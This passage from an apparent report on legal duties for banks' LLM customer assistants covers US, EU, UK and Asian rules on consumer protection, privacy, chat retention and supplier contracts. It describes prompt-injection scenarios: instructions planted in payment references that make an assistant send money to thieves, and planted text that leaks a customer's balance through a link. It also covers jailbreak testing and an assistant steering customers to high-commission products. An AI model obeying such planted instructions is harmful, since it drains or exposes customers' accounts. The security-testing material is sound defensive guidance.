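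The administration wanted deeper cuts, but in June 2026 an appeals court blocked its attempt to fire nearly two-thirds of the CFPB's staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The following month, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (Berry, 2026) reported that a judge had put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. The nominee told senators he had an "open mind" about staffing (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). A future director could therefore revive examinations and might review chatbot conversations from 2026.

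The bureau says its new priorities reduce regulatory burden and respect the limits on its authority. It plans to focus less on companies in states that have and use "ample authority" of their own. But GAO found that the bureau had not defined "ample authority" or identified the companies. The bureau had also stopped taking part in multistate examinations and withdrawn from joint enforcement with the states.

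State attorneys general can take on some of the enforcement that the CFPB has given up. In August 2025, New York's attorney general sued the company that runs the payment service Zelle, five months after the CFPB had dropped a similar case. In February 2026, New York expanded its general consumer law, which had covered deception, to let the attorney general also sue over unfair and abusive practices. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reported on 7 December that the state's regulators wanted to know who pays when an assistant recommends a credit card or bank account. An assistant that claims to find the best card for a customer but favours the one with the highest commission could meet the federal test for abuse, because the customer relies on it to act in their interests.

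States have the least power over national banks, which include most of the largest banks. Under Dodd-Frank, a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce CFPB regulations made under the Act, but not to enforce the Act's UDAAP ban directly. A state can often enforce its own consumer law in court unless federal banking law displaces it. But it cannot send examiners into a national bank, so it may learn about a faulty assistant only after customers complain. The OCC can examine these banks and act against unfair or deceptive practices.

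Customers can also sue under the laws that Regulations E, Z and B implement. They have no right to sue under the federal UDAAP ban, though many state consumer laws let them bring similar claims. A bank that ignores disputes because the CFPB has weakened could still face a class action.

### No known penalty over an LLM assistant

As of early December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have penalised a bank over an LLM assistant. The assistants may still have treated customers badly, since supervisors can make a bank fix problems confidentially and investigations take years. Without a public precedent, nobody can say with confidence how large a penalty would be or how many false answers would lead to one.

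The closest federal case involved Hello Digit, a financial technology company whose algorithm moved customers' money into savings. The company promised that the tool would not cause overdrafts and that customers would be reimbursed if it did. The tool regularly caused overdrafts, and the company often refused to reimburse customers. In August 2022 the CFPB found the company's promises deceptive and ordered it to compensate customers and pay a $2.7 million penalty.

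The Hello Digit case shows that a company can't blame an algorithm for breaking its promises. But Hello Digit's marketing made those promises, whereas an LLM can make one that nobody at the bank approved. Hello Digit had also received tens of thousands of reimbursement requests, so the case offers little guidance on a bank that finds and corrects a few dozen false replies.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is closer to the overdraft example. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, although the airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada denied that it was liable for information its chatbot provided. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and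 fees.

The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check one part of the airline's website against another. A link to the correct fee schedule may therefore not protect a bank whose assistant misstates a fee. However, this was a small-claims decision about an airline, and it binds no other court. The tribunal awarded compensation but imposed no penalty, and it did not establish that the chatbot used an LLM. Moffatt was also an honest customer, so the case does not settle what a bank owes someone who manipulates its assistant for gain.

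PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported in July that courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for false answers their chatbots had generated. Banks can face far larger sums when they fail fraud victims. Prickett (2026), in *Australian regulator calls $24.6 million HSBC Australia fine a world first*, reported a penalty over customer fraud protection that had no stated connection with AI. But an assistant that mishandles thousands of fraud reports could create the same kind of problem.

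### Britain's Consumer Duty and Hong Kong's circular

Britain has a broad binding rule that does not mention AI, while Hong Kong has specific guidance on generative AI that banks are not legally bound to follow.

The FCA's Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. Firms must also communicate in a way customers are likely to understand, avoid putting up unreasonable barriers to support, and monitor the outcomes their customers get.

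In the overdraft example, the bank would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable, because LLMs are well known for stating false things confidently. A "doom loop" would be a fairly clear barrier to support. The duty gives customers no specific right to know that a reply came from AI, to refuse the assistant or to speak to a person. But the FCA expects firms to handle unusual problems and the needs of vulnerable customers, which few banks could do through an assistant alone. Customers cannot sue over a breach of the duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

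Under HKMA's circular *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (19 August 2024), banks should tell customers that they are using generative AI, what it is for and what its limitations are. They should also define the assistant's scope clearly. In the early stage of deployment, they should, "as far as practicable", let customers opt out and ask for human help with an AI-generated decision. If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to have those decisions reviewed.

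Shen's *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines* calls the HKMA's guidelines non-binding, but the HKMA says it expects banks to apply them. The HKMA's register lists the circular's annex, which summarizes its 2019 consumer principles, as current.

| Question | Britain | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Must the bank disclose the AI? | Not expressly under the Consumer Duty | Yes, with its purpose and limitations |
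| Can the customer opt out? | No specific right | Yes in the early stage, where practicable, or a review of decisions instead |
| Can the customer reach a person? | The bank must provide adequate support, which will often need one | The customer can ask for human intervention in AI-generated decisions |
| Does it bind the bank? | Yes | No, but the supervisor expects banks to follow it |

The HKMA also expects a "human-in-the-loop" in the early stage to make sure the output is accurate and not misleading, though human review of every reply in a live chat is hardly practical. The circular doesn't define when the early stage ends, so it is unclear whether a Hong Kong bank that launched its assistant two years ago still has to offer the opt-out.

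## Handling what customers type and what the assistant can see

Customers often tell an assistant more than it needs. Suppose a logged-in customer types their full card number, followed by "I missed two loan payments because I was in hospital. Did my wife pay the gas bill from our joint account?" The bank now holds health information and details about a second person, and the assistant will fetch account records to answer. Privacy law applies differently at each place the message goes.

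| Place | What happens there | Main duty in the United States | Main duty in the EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The customer types and sends the message | Secure the channel and, in California, get consent if an outside company reads the chat | Explain how the bank will use the data, and ask for no more than it needs |
| Model supplier | The LLM processes the message and the fetched records | Share only what the service needs, and limit reuse | Bind the supplier to the bank's instructions, with extra safeguards if data goes abroad |
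| Logs | The bank, and often the supplier, store copies | Restrict access and dispose of copies securely | Set a time limit, and give customers their data on request |
| Later training | Someone uses old chats to improve a model | Check that the privacy notice and the sharing rules allow it | Find a separate legal basis, because the model may absorb personal data |

Deleting a chat from the app does not delete the supplier's copy, so the bank needs to list every copy. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's November framework suggests that banks consider the new data an assistant creates through prompts, outputs, logs and customer feedback. A bank may also review its privacy analysis whenever the model, supplier or purpose changes.

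### The Gramm-Leach-Bliley rules

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal privacy law for American banks. Its privacy part limits whom a bank may share customer information with, and its safeguards part requires the bank to protect that information.

Under the privacy rule, a bank must normally let customers opt out before it shares their nonpublic information with an unaffiliated company. Exceptions cover companies that help the bank provide its services, so a bank can send a chat to an LLM supplier without offering an opt-out. But the supplier may then use the information only for the purpose the exception allows. Answering the customer's question clearly qualifies. Training a general model that the supplier sells to other companies probably does not, so a bank that allowed this would need to tell customers and let them opt out.

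Federal banking agencies set the standards banks must follow to safeguard customer information. A bank must assess threats to that information, restrict access to authorized people, oversee its suppliers and dispose of data properly. The standards also call for controls to stop employees from giving customer information to people who try to get it by fraud. The agencies had in mind callers who pretend to be the account holder, but an assistant that gives someone's balance to a former spouse fails in much the same way.

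Customers cannot sue under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so enforcement depends mostly on supervisors. The CFPB said in its chatbot report that banks should treat chat logs containing personal information as sensitive and keep them secure. It also called for rigorous security testing and thorough audits of suppliers.

### Wiretap suits in California

The larger litigation risk comes from the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against telephone tapping. It allows people to claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). If 10,000 customers each had one chat that violated the act, together they could claim at least $50 million.

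The wiretap section exempts the parties to a conversation, so a bank can read its own customers' chats. The AI supplier, however, may count as an outsider who is listening in. If it does, customers can also sue the bank for helping it.

Courts use two tests. Under the "extension" test, the supplier is merely the bank's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, it is enough that the supplier could do so, as Jones Walker explains. Several recent rulings have used the second test:

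- In *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025), callers sued over Google's AI software for call centres. Google argued that its contracts prohibited it from using the calls to train models. National Law Review reports that the court still found the capability, because Google's terms allowed such use if the business customer agreed.
- In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (August 2025), a woman ordering a pizza thought she was speaking to a Domino's employee. She alleged that an AI supplier had recorded her name, address and card details and used such calls to improve its product, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). The court let her claims proceed.
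- In *Valencia v. Invoca* (November 2025), the court allowed a claim over software that searched calls for phrases and analysed callers' feelings.

*Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) contrasts these cases with *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, which an Illinois federal court dismissed in January 2026. The plaintiff relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The court decided that AI transcription and analysis were part of the phone provider's core service.

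A retailer in California defeated a claim over its website chat because its expert showed that the chat supplier could not have read messages in transit, according to Inside Class Actions' *California court dismisses wiretapping claims* (2026). A bank that uses an outside LLM would struggle to use the same defense, since the LLM has to process each message to answer it.

None of these defendants was a bank, and most of the rulings came before either side had to prove its facts. Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* (2026) described the results as mixed and said guidance from appeals courts would help. The suits have continued, and in August 2026 a judge refused to dismiss wiretap claims against the transcription company Otter.ai (Dinzeo, *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, 2026).

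Consent is the safest defence for now. Before the first message, the bank could tell the customer that an outside AI company will process the chat as it happens, and ask them to agree. Farley and Saladrigas warn that the usual "this call may be recorded" notice may not be enough. A contract that prohibits the supplier from reusing chats still helps, but under the capability test the bank is better off if the supplier cannot keep them. The bank should also read the supplier's marketing, because plaintiffs' lawyers search it for claims about training models on customer conversations.

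### Lawful basis and data minimisation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. When a customer asks about their own account, the bank can usually rely on its contract with them as its legal basis. It can often rely on "legitimate interests" to check chats for fraud, but it must identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data and weigh the interest against the customer's rights.

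Using the same chats to train a model is a separate purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepts in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that developing a conversational agent can be a legitimate interest. The bank still has to show that no less intrusive method would work, and invented conversations might be enough for many training tasks. Britain has recently loosened its rules on reusing data, and organisations there now have much more freedom to use it for AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*.

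Health information needs additional justification under both laws. A bank can't stop customers from mentioning a hospital stay, but it can have software remove such details, along with card numbers, before storing the chat.

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. To answer the question about the gas bill, the assistant needs to see only one payment from the joint account. A tool that returns two years of transactions gives the LLM hundreds of irrelevant entries, any of which could appear in a reply or contain planted instructions.

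The bank must also carry out an impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. An account assistant will probably need one because it applies new technology to financial records on a large scale. The assessment should describe what could go wrong and how the bank will prevent it, so it is a good place to consider prompt injection. If the risk remains high despite the bank's precautions, the bank must consult the data protection authority before launch.

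### When the model invents a fact about a customer

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for its purpose, and a bank must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that isn't. If an assistant wrongly tells a customer that they missed their March payment, that statement is still personal data because it is about an identifiable person. The EDPB similarly says that information drawn from a model can be personal data even if it is an incorrect statistical inference.

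The payment record was right all along, so the bank has to stop the false statement from spreading rather than correct its records. If the assistant saves a summary of each chat to the customer's file, an employee might read "missed March payment" months later and refuse a loan. The bank should therefore take facts about accounts only from its official records and label the assistant's summaries as unverified.

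An assistant's wrong statement is harder to correct in the transcript, because the transcript accurately records what the assistant said and changing it would destroy evidence the customer might need. Adding a note that the statement was wrong corrects the error and preserves the evidence.

### What a trained model may remember

In its opinion, the EDPB also concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, although some developers argue that models contain no personal data because they consist of numbers and not records. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, or obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Authorities should judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

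A bank that fine-tunes an LLM on customer chats may have trouble passing this test. It may also undo its own access controls. A database can check a user's permissions before returning a record, but the model could reveal anything it learned from the chats to any user.

A bank that buys an LLM should also check whether the developer obtained its training data lawfully. The EDPB says the bank should look at where the data came from and whether any authority or court has made a finding against the developer. It expects more thorough checks when the bank's use poses more risk. In the worst case, an authority could order the developer to erase the model, and the bank would need a replacement.

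### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the bank relies on the contract or consent exception, the customer can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

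Having an employee make the final decision does not always take a bank outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. But a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) held that the score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning could apply inside a bank. If an assistant interviews loan applicants and labels some unsuitable, and staff nearly always follow the label, the label may count as the decision. Blocking someone's only account on suspicion of fraud could also count as significant, while choosing which help page to show would not.

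Britain replaced its Article 22 on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the law went from generally prohibiting automated decisions to permitting them with safeguards. The main restriction now covers only significant decisions based entirely or partly on especially sensitive data, such as health information (Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*). A British bank could therefore let software refuse an overdraft if the bank tells the customer and offers human review. But the stricter rule could apply if the software also considered the customer's remark about being in hospital.

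Draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*). The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. It must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon expected later that year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026).

Since 19 June 2026, organisations in Britain have also needed a procedure for data protection complaints, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). An assistant should be able to recognise "Why do you have my old address?" as a possible complaint.

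The EU may loosen its law too. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) criticised a European Commission proposal to turn Article 22 into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own (White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text, banks should follow the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling.

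### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires organisations to take reasonable steps to secure personal data. They must also make a reasonable effort to keep the data accurate if they are likely to use it in a decision about someone. The regulator's 2024 guidelines explain how the Act applies to AI that makes recommendations or decisions. Separate banking secrecy law restricts what banks may disclose. Hong Kong's privacy ordinance has similar principles on accuracy, retention and security. In 2024, its privacy commissioner published a non-binding framework that recommends risk assessments and human oversight for organisations that buy AI systems. Neither law has a general ban on automated decisions like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

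### Keeping transcripts and deleting them

Banks have good reasons to keep complete transcripts. They may have to prove that a customer authorized a payment, and they can recognize an attack spread over twenty messages only if they can read all of them. Some records must also be kept for a minimum period. American banks must keep evidence of compliance with Regulation E for two years and most records of consumer credit applications for 25 months. EU investment rules require firms to keep communications about client orders for at least five years.

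Privacy law, by contrast, limits how long a bank may keep transcripts. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but a bank may keep identifiable data only as long as it needs it. A customer can't make the bank erase a record that the law requires it to keep, but possible use in testing is a much weaker reason to keep one. Old transcripts also attract thieves, because they contain things customers typed that appear nowhere else in the bank's systems.

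It is better for a bank to set different retention periods for different kinds of chat. The bank could keep chats about disputes, payments and credit for as long as the law requires, with access limited to a few employees. It could delete questions about opening hours within weeks. For monitoring, it could keep a sample of chats for longer with names and account numbers removed, though a detailed description of someone's situation can still identify them.

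Besides the visible chat, the bank needs to log the text the assistant received, its tool requests and the version of its standing instructions in use. To avoid copying every transaction into the log, the bank can store reference numbers for the original records, as long as those records don't change.

Red-team testers can use invented customers and accounts, so the bank can keep the test transcripts for years without holding anyone's private data. The bank needs real chats mainly to learn what customers ask and to investigate actual attacks.

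A bank's AI supplier may keep a copy of customers' chats even when the bank's policy is to delete them. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve many users' chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect OpenAI customers whose chats the company had agreed not to store, so a bank gets more protection from a supplier that stores nothing than from one that promises to delete.

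### Access limits outside the model

A limit in the bank's own software protects records better than an instruction to the LLM. In the example of the former spouse's balance, if the balance tool accepts any account number, the user can get the balance as long as the LLM accepts a false claim that the account is still joint. If the bank's server instead identifies the customer from the login and returns only that customer's records, the LLM never receives the former spouse's balance.

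Instructions also give less protection when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, the lowest success rate in the test of banking chatbots described earlier. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Repeated attempts do not help against a correctly built server check.

Access limits do not stop every disclosure. An impostor who has logged in as the customer will pass the access check. Text planted by an attacker could also make the assistant put the customer's own balance into a web link that sends it to the attacker. The bank can reduce the damage by blocking links to outside sites, hiding most digits of account numbers and asking for a fresh login before showing sensitive details. The assistant's tools should also return as little data as possible, both for security and to meet the bank's privacy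 duty to minimise data.

### How much testing "appropriate" security requires

The GDPR requires security "appropriate" to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost. Article 32 lists regular testing of security measures among the steps a bank should take where appropriate. Under the American safeguards standards, banks should also test key controls regularly, at a frequency based on their own risk assessment, and have independent people run or review the tests. None of these texts mentions prompt injection or sets an acceptable attack success rate.

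A 2018 attack on Ticketmaster's British business shows how a regulator may apply the general wording. The company had put a supplier's chatbot on its payments page. Hackers altered the chatbot's ordinary web code, not an LLM, to record what customers entered. According to the CFPB's report, the attack affected 9.4 million people and involved the details of 60,000 payment cards. Ticketmaster could not blame its supplier, and the ICO fined it £1.25 million in 2020, partly because it had not properly assessed the risks of using a chatbot on that page.

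The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. A bank with no record of testing would have difficulty proving this. By 2026 prompt injection was a well-known attack and fairly easy to test for, so it would be hard to justify launching an account assistant without doing so.

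A sensible reading of the law would therefore require the bank to try to obtain another customer's records through an account assistant, including by using planted text, before launch and after major changes. The bank should test the server's access check directly as well as through the chat, because a broken check can go unnoticed if the LLM refuses the request. An information assistant with no access to customer records needs much less testing.

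Passing tests against known attacks is evidence that an assistant resists those attacks, but not others. The EDPB makes this point about testing whether models are anonymous, and it also applies to security. A bank that last tested in January may therefore have little evidence about a jailbreak that began circulating in June.

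## Buying the model from an outside supplier

Test results also become less reliable when the supplier changes the model. Most banks rent their LLMs, and many know little about them. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) gives more figures from the 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

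### Who answers for what

A bank often buys a finished chat product from a software company. That company rents an LLM through a cloud host, and the LLM may come from a separate developer. The bank may have a contract only with the software company.

| Firm | What it controls | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The LLM's training, and when each version retires | Which tools and instructions the bank has added |
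| Cloud host | The computers, where they store data, and often a content filter | Whether the answers are right |
| Chat product company | The document search, the links to tools, and instructions shared by all its clients | The bank's real policies and exceptions |
| Bank | What the assistant may do, and its access to accounts and payments | How the developer trained or changed the LLM |

A bank that buys its model from an outside supplier still answers to its customers and supervisor for what the model does. The OCC's *Third-Party Relationships* (2020) states that using a third party "does not diminish the bank's responsibility" to operate safely and obey the law. Regulators have since replaced that document but kept the principle. The bank's contracts with the supplier only determine how the two firms divide the cost of any failure.

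Suppose thieves plant instructions in payment references that make a bank's assistant send them £1,500 from each of 2,000 accounts. The LLM followed the instructions, the chat product passed them on without a warning, and the bank let the payment tool add new payees. The LLM developer, the chat company and the bank can each plausibly blame the others. If the chat company's contract caps its liability at a year's fees of £200,000, the bank could be left with £2.8 million of the £3 million loss.

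### The American guidance, stage by stage

In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on third-party relationships, which covers almost any business arrangement between a bank and another company. Unlike the April 2026 model risk guidance, it does not exclude generative AI, so it is the main interagency guidance for a rented LLM. It is not binding, but the agencies expect banks to take more care when a supplier supports a critical activity. The guidance covers five stages of a third-party relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination (Consumer Bankers Association, 2025).

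During planning, the bank works out why it wants the service and what could go wrong. For an LLM, it should decide which tools the assistant needs, what data will leave the bank and how it will serve customers if the supplier fails. A bank that chooses a product before making these decisions may end up with a payment tool it doesn't need.

Due diligence covers the supplier's finances, experience, security and subcontractors. With a chat product, the subcontractor that makes the LLM may matter more than the supplier. The bank should ask which LLM version it will get and what the supplier can replace without asking the bank. If the supplier won't answer, the agencies expect the bank to look for other evidence, then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or choose another supplier.

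The contract should cover performance, audits, data, subcontractors and liability, among other things. Many technology contracts measure performance mainly by uptime, but an assistant could be available 99.9% of the time and still promise refunds the bank doesn't offer. The contract should also set a deadline for fixing any jailbreak the bank reports.

An annual review may be enough to monitor an ordinary supplier. For an LLM, the bank also needs to read samples of conversations, track changes to the model and repeat its attack tests.

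When a bank leaves a supplier, it recovers its data or has the supplier destroy it, and moves the service elsewhere or closes it. The bank can take its standing instructions and test questions to a new supplier, but usually not a fine-tuned LLM, because the developer owns the underlying model. A new LLM will respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank has to test the assistant again.

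As of 5 December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have replaced the 2023 guidance. In June they removed references to reputation risk from 15 interagency documents, according to Cooley's *Agencies Strip Reputation Risk From Interagency Supervisory Guidance*, but those edits did not change the five stages. A larger revision is possible. In May, the Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and three other trade groups published recommendations on third-party risk management. The OCC has also asked about the difficulties community banks have negotiating with essential suppliers and whether changing its guidance would help, according to Compliance Alliance.

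The OCC's November framework for examiners puts supplier risk under "assurance", the pillar that covers evidence that controls continue to work. A supplier's signed promise is weak evidence that they do.

### Examining the supplier directly

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank has another company perform a service covered by the Act, the bank's federal supervisor can examine and regulate that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Federal banking agencies have long used this power to examine companies that process payments or run banks' core software. The bank must notify its supervisor about a covered service within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

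The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. A chat product that reads accounts and prepares transfers probably qualifies. It is less clear whether the Act covers an LLM developer that has no contract with the bank. The developer processes the bank's data, but it could argue that it sells a general tool and performs no banking function. Even if it is covered, the Act would let examiners inspect only the work it does for banks. An examination doesn't certify that a product is safe.

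### DORA's contracts, registers and overseers

DORA, the EU's law on technology risk, has applied since January 2025. It treats any outside company that provides information and communications technology (ICT) services, including software and cloud computing, as a third-party provider, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. A company that rents out an LLM fits this description.

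Every ICT contract must describe the service, say where the supplier will process data, and cover security, help during incidents, return of data and termination. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also include:

- precise performance targets
- notice of developments that could materially affect the service
- rights for the bank and its supervisors to inspect and audit the supplier
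- an exit plan with a suitable transition period
- cooperation with penetration tests, where the bank has to run them

An assistant that only provides information will often fall below this threshold, but one that handles payments could exceed it if its failure would seriously disrupt the bank's services or cause the bank to breach its legal duties.

Each bank must also keep a register of its ICT contracts. For critical functions, the register extends to important subcontractors, which can include the developer behind a chat product. The three European supervisory authorities used these registers to identify the suppliers on which the financial system most depends, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and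 Microsoft.

None of the 19 companies designated under DORA is a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference on 2 December expected such developers to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. The overseer of a designated company can demand information, inspect the company and make recommendations. It can also impose penalties, mainly for refusing to cooperate. Designation would give supervisors more information about a developer but would not certify its LLM for banking.

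### Britain and Singapore

Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms, and the Bank of England, PRA and FCA oversee them jointly. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has noted that, as banks use more AI, the government may need to designate some specialist AI developers, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

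These companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and client firms informed, particularly during major incidents. However, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), oversight covers only the resilience of the services these companies provide to British financial firms. Regulators can check whether a cloud host could recover from an outage, but the regime does not cover whether an LLM running on its computers invents fee waivers. Banks keep their own duties under existing outsourcing rules, and the PRA expects contracts for important outsourced services to include audit rights and exit plans.

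In Singapore, a binding notice on outsourcing has applied to banks since December 2024, so a bank that rents an LLM today already has duties to manage some of its suppliers. The MAS guidelines that make banks accountable for third-party AI will apply from October 2027.

### When the supplier changes the model

Developers often let customers request either a dated version of an LLM, which stays the same, or whichever version is newest. A bank should use a dated version so that it can test the next one before switching. Other parts of the system can still change, such as the hosting company's content filter or the instructions that the chatbot supplier gives all its clients' assistants. The developer will also retire the dated version eventually, perhaps before the bank is ready to switch.

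DORA requires notice of material developments, but if an update made the LLM easier to jailbreak while the service kept running normally, the supplier might argue that nothing material had happened. The contract should therefore define a change as anything that could alter the assistant's replies or actions, including new filters and subcontractors. It could require 60 days' notice, early access to the new version for testing and the right to keep the old one until the tests are finished. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because a 60-day wait would leave the assistant exposed to known jailbreaks. The supplier could notify the bank of those fixes the same day.

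A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can still look for unannounced changes by running the same set of attacks every week. With 300 attempts, the bank would see about 3 successes if the attack success rate were 1% and about 15 if it were 5%. With only 20 attempts, it would see no successes about 36% of the time even at the 5% rate. If the results suddenly get worse, the bank can turn off the payment tool while it investigates.

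### Why a system card is not enough

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes about an LLM. It describes the developer's tests and the weaknesses they found, and it may give attack success rates for jailbreaks and prompt injection. A bank can use the card to compare LLMs and decide what to test first.

A model's system card gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the risk of a bank's assistant. Suppose the card reports that prompt injection worked in 0.5% of attempts. That figure depends on which attacks the developer used, how many tries each attacker had and which tools the LLM could use. If the bank tells its assistant to be as helpful as possible and adds a tool that reads payment references written by strangers, injections could succeed ten times as often. But a successful injection might do no harm if the payment system blocks new payees.

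The chat company's tests are more relevant because they include the document search and tools. But the company may have run them on a demonstration bank with invented products and a simplified payment system. The bank needs test results for its own configuration, and it can run those tests itself or commission them.

Outside checking of developers' claims is also limited. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

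### Suppliers that refuse an audit

A supplier with thousands of business customers may refuse to let each of them send auditors. Several banks can share one audit instead, or a bank can accept an independent security report. Such a report may show who has access to the supplier's servers, but it usually provides no evidence about whether a bank's customer can get the LLM to reveal someone else's balance.

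In the EU, a bank's contract with a supplier must include audit rights if the service supports a critical function. The bank can agree to other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect the supplier's other clients, but it should not rely on certificates alone indefinitely. Under the more flexible American guidance, a bank may accept weaker audit rights if it understands the risk and reduces it in other ways, for example by not giving the assistant a payment tool.

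Permission to test the assistant by attacking it may be more useful to a bank than the right to audit the supplier. Suppliers' standard terms often prohibit attempts to get around the model's safeguards, so the bank's testers could breach the contract or have their access suspended. The bank should get written permission before testing starts.

### Relying on a few developers

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. In the euro area, nearly nine in ten significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). If many banks use the same LLM, one outage could stop all their assistants, and a jailbreak that works at one bank may work at the others.

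Governments can also cut off access to a model. In July 2026, a parliamentary committee argued that recent American restrictions showed how foreign powers could remove access to key technologies (*UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). The concern would apply equally to a British bank that rents an American LLM.

A bank could keep a second LLM as a backup, but it would have to test both models and keep the tests up to date. For most information assistants, a rule-based menu and enough telephone staff would be cheaper. A payments assistant needs another way for customers to pay and report fraud, which the bank's ordinary app and phone line can provide.

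### What to obtain before launch

| What to obtain | Usually from | If the bank can't get it |
|---|---|---|
| The name and role of every company in the chain | Chat product company | Keep customer records out of the assistant |
| The exact LLM version and its expected retirement date | Developer or chat product company | Run fixed tests every week to detect changes |
| A model-change clause with notice and time to test | The company that signs the contract | Turn off sensitive tools after a change until tests are complete |
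| Written permission to attack the bank's own configuration | Every company whose terms restrict testing | Do not launch an account or payments assistant |
| The system card, plus test methods and failures | Developer and chat product company | Give the supplier's safety claims little weight |
| Audit rights or a suitable alternative | Chat product company, covering its subcontractors | Choose another supplier if the law requires these rights; otherwise limit the assistant's access |
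| Limits on storing and reusing chats | Developer, host and chat product company | Do not send customers' data |
| Deadlines for reporting incidents and fixing weaknesses | The company that signs the contract | Make sure the bank can disable the assistant itself |
| A liability cap that reflects the possible loss | The company that signs the contract | Lower the assistant's payment limits |
| An exit plan, including the return or deletion of data | Chat product company and host | Keep a tested backup service and store essential records at the bank |

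## Security rules, resilience tests and incident reports

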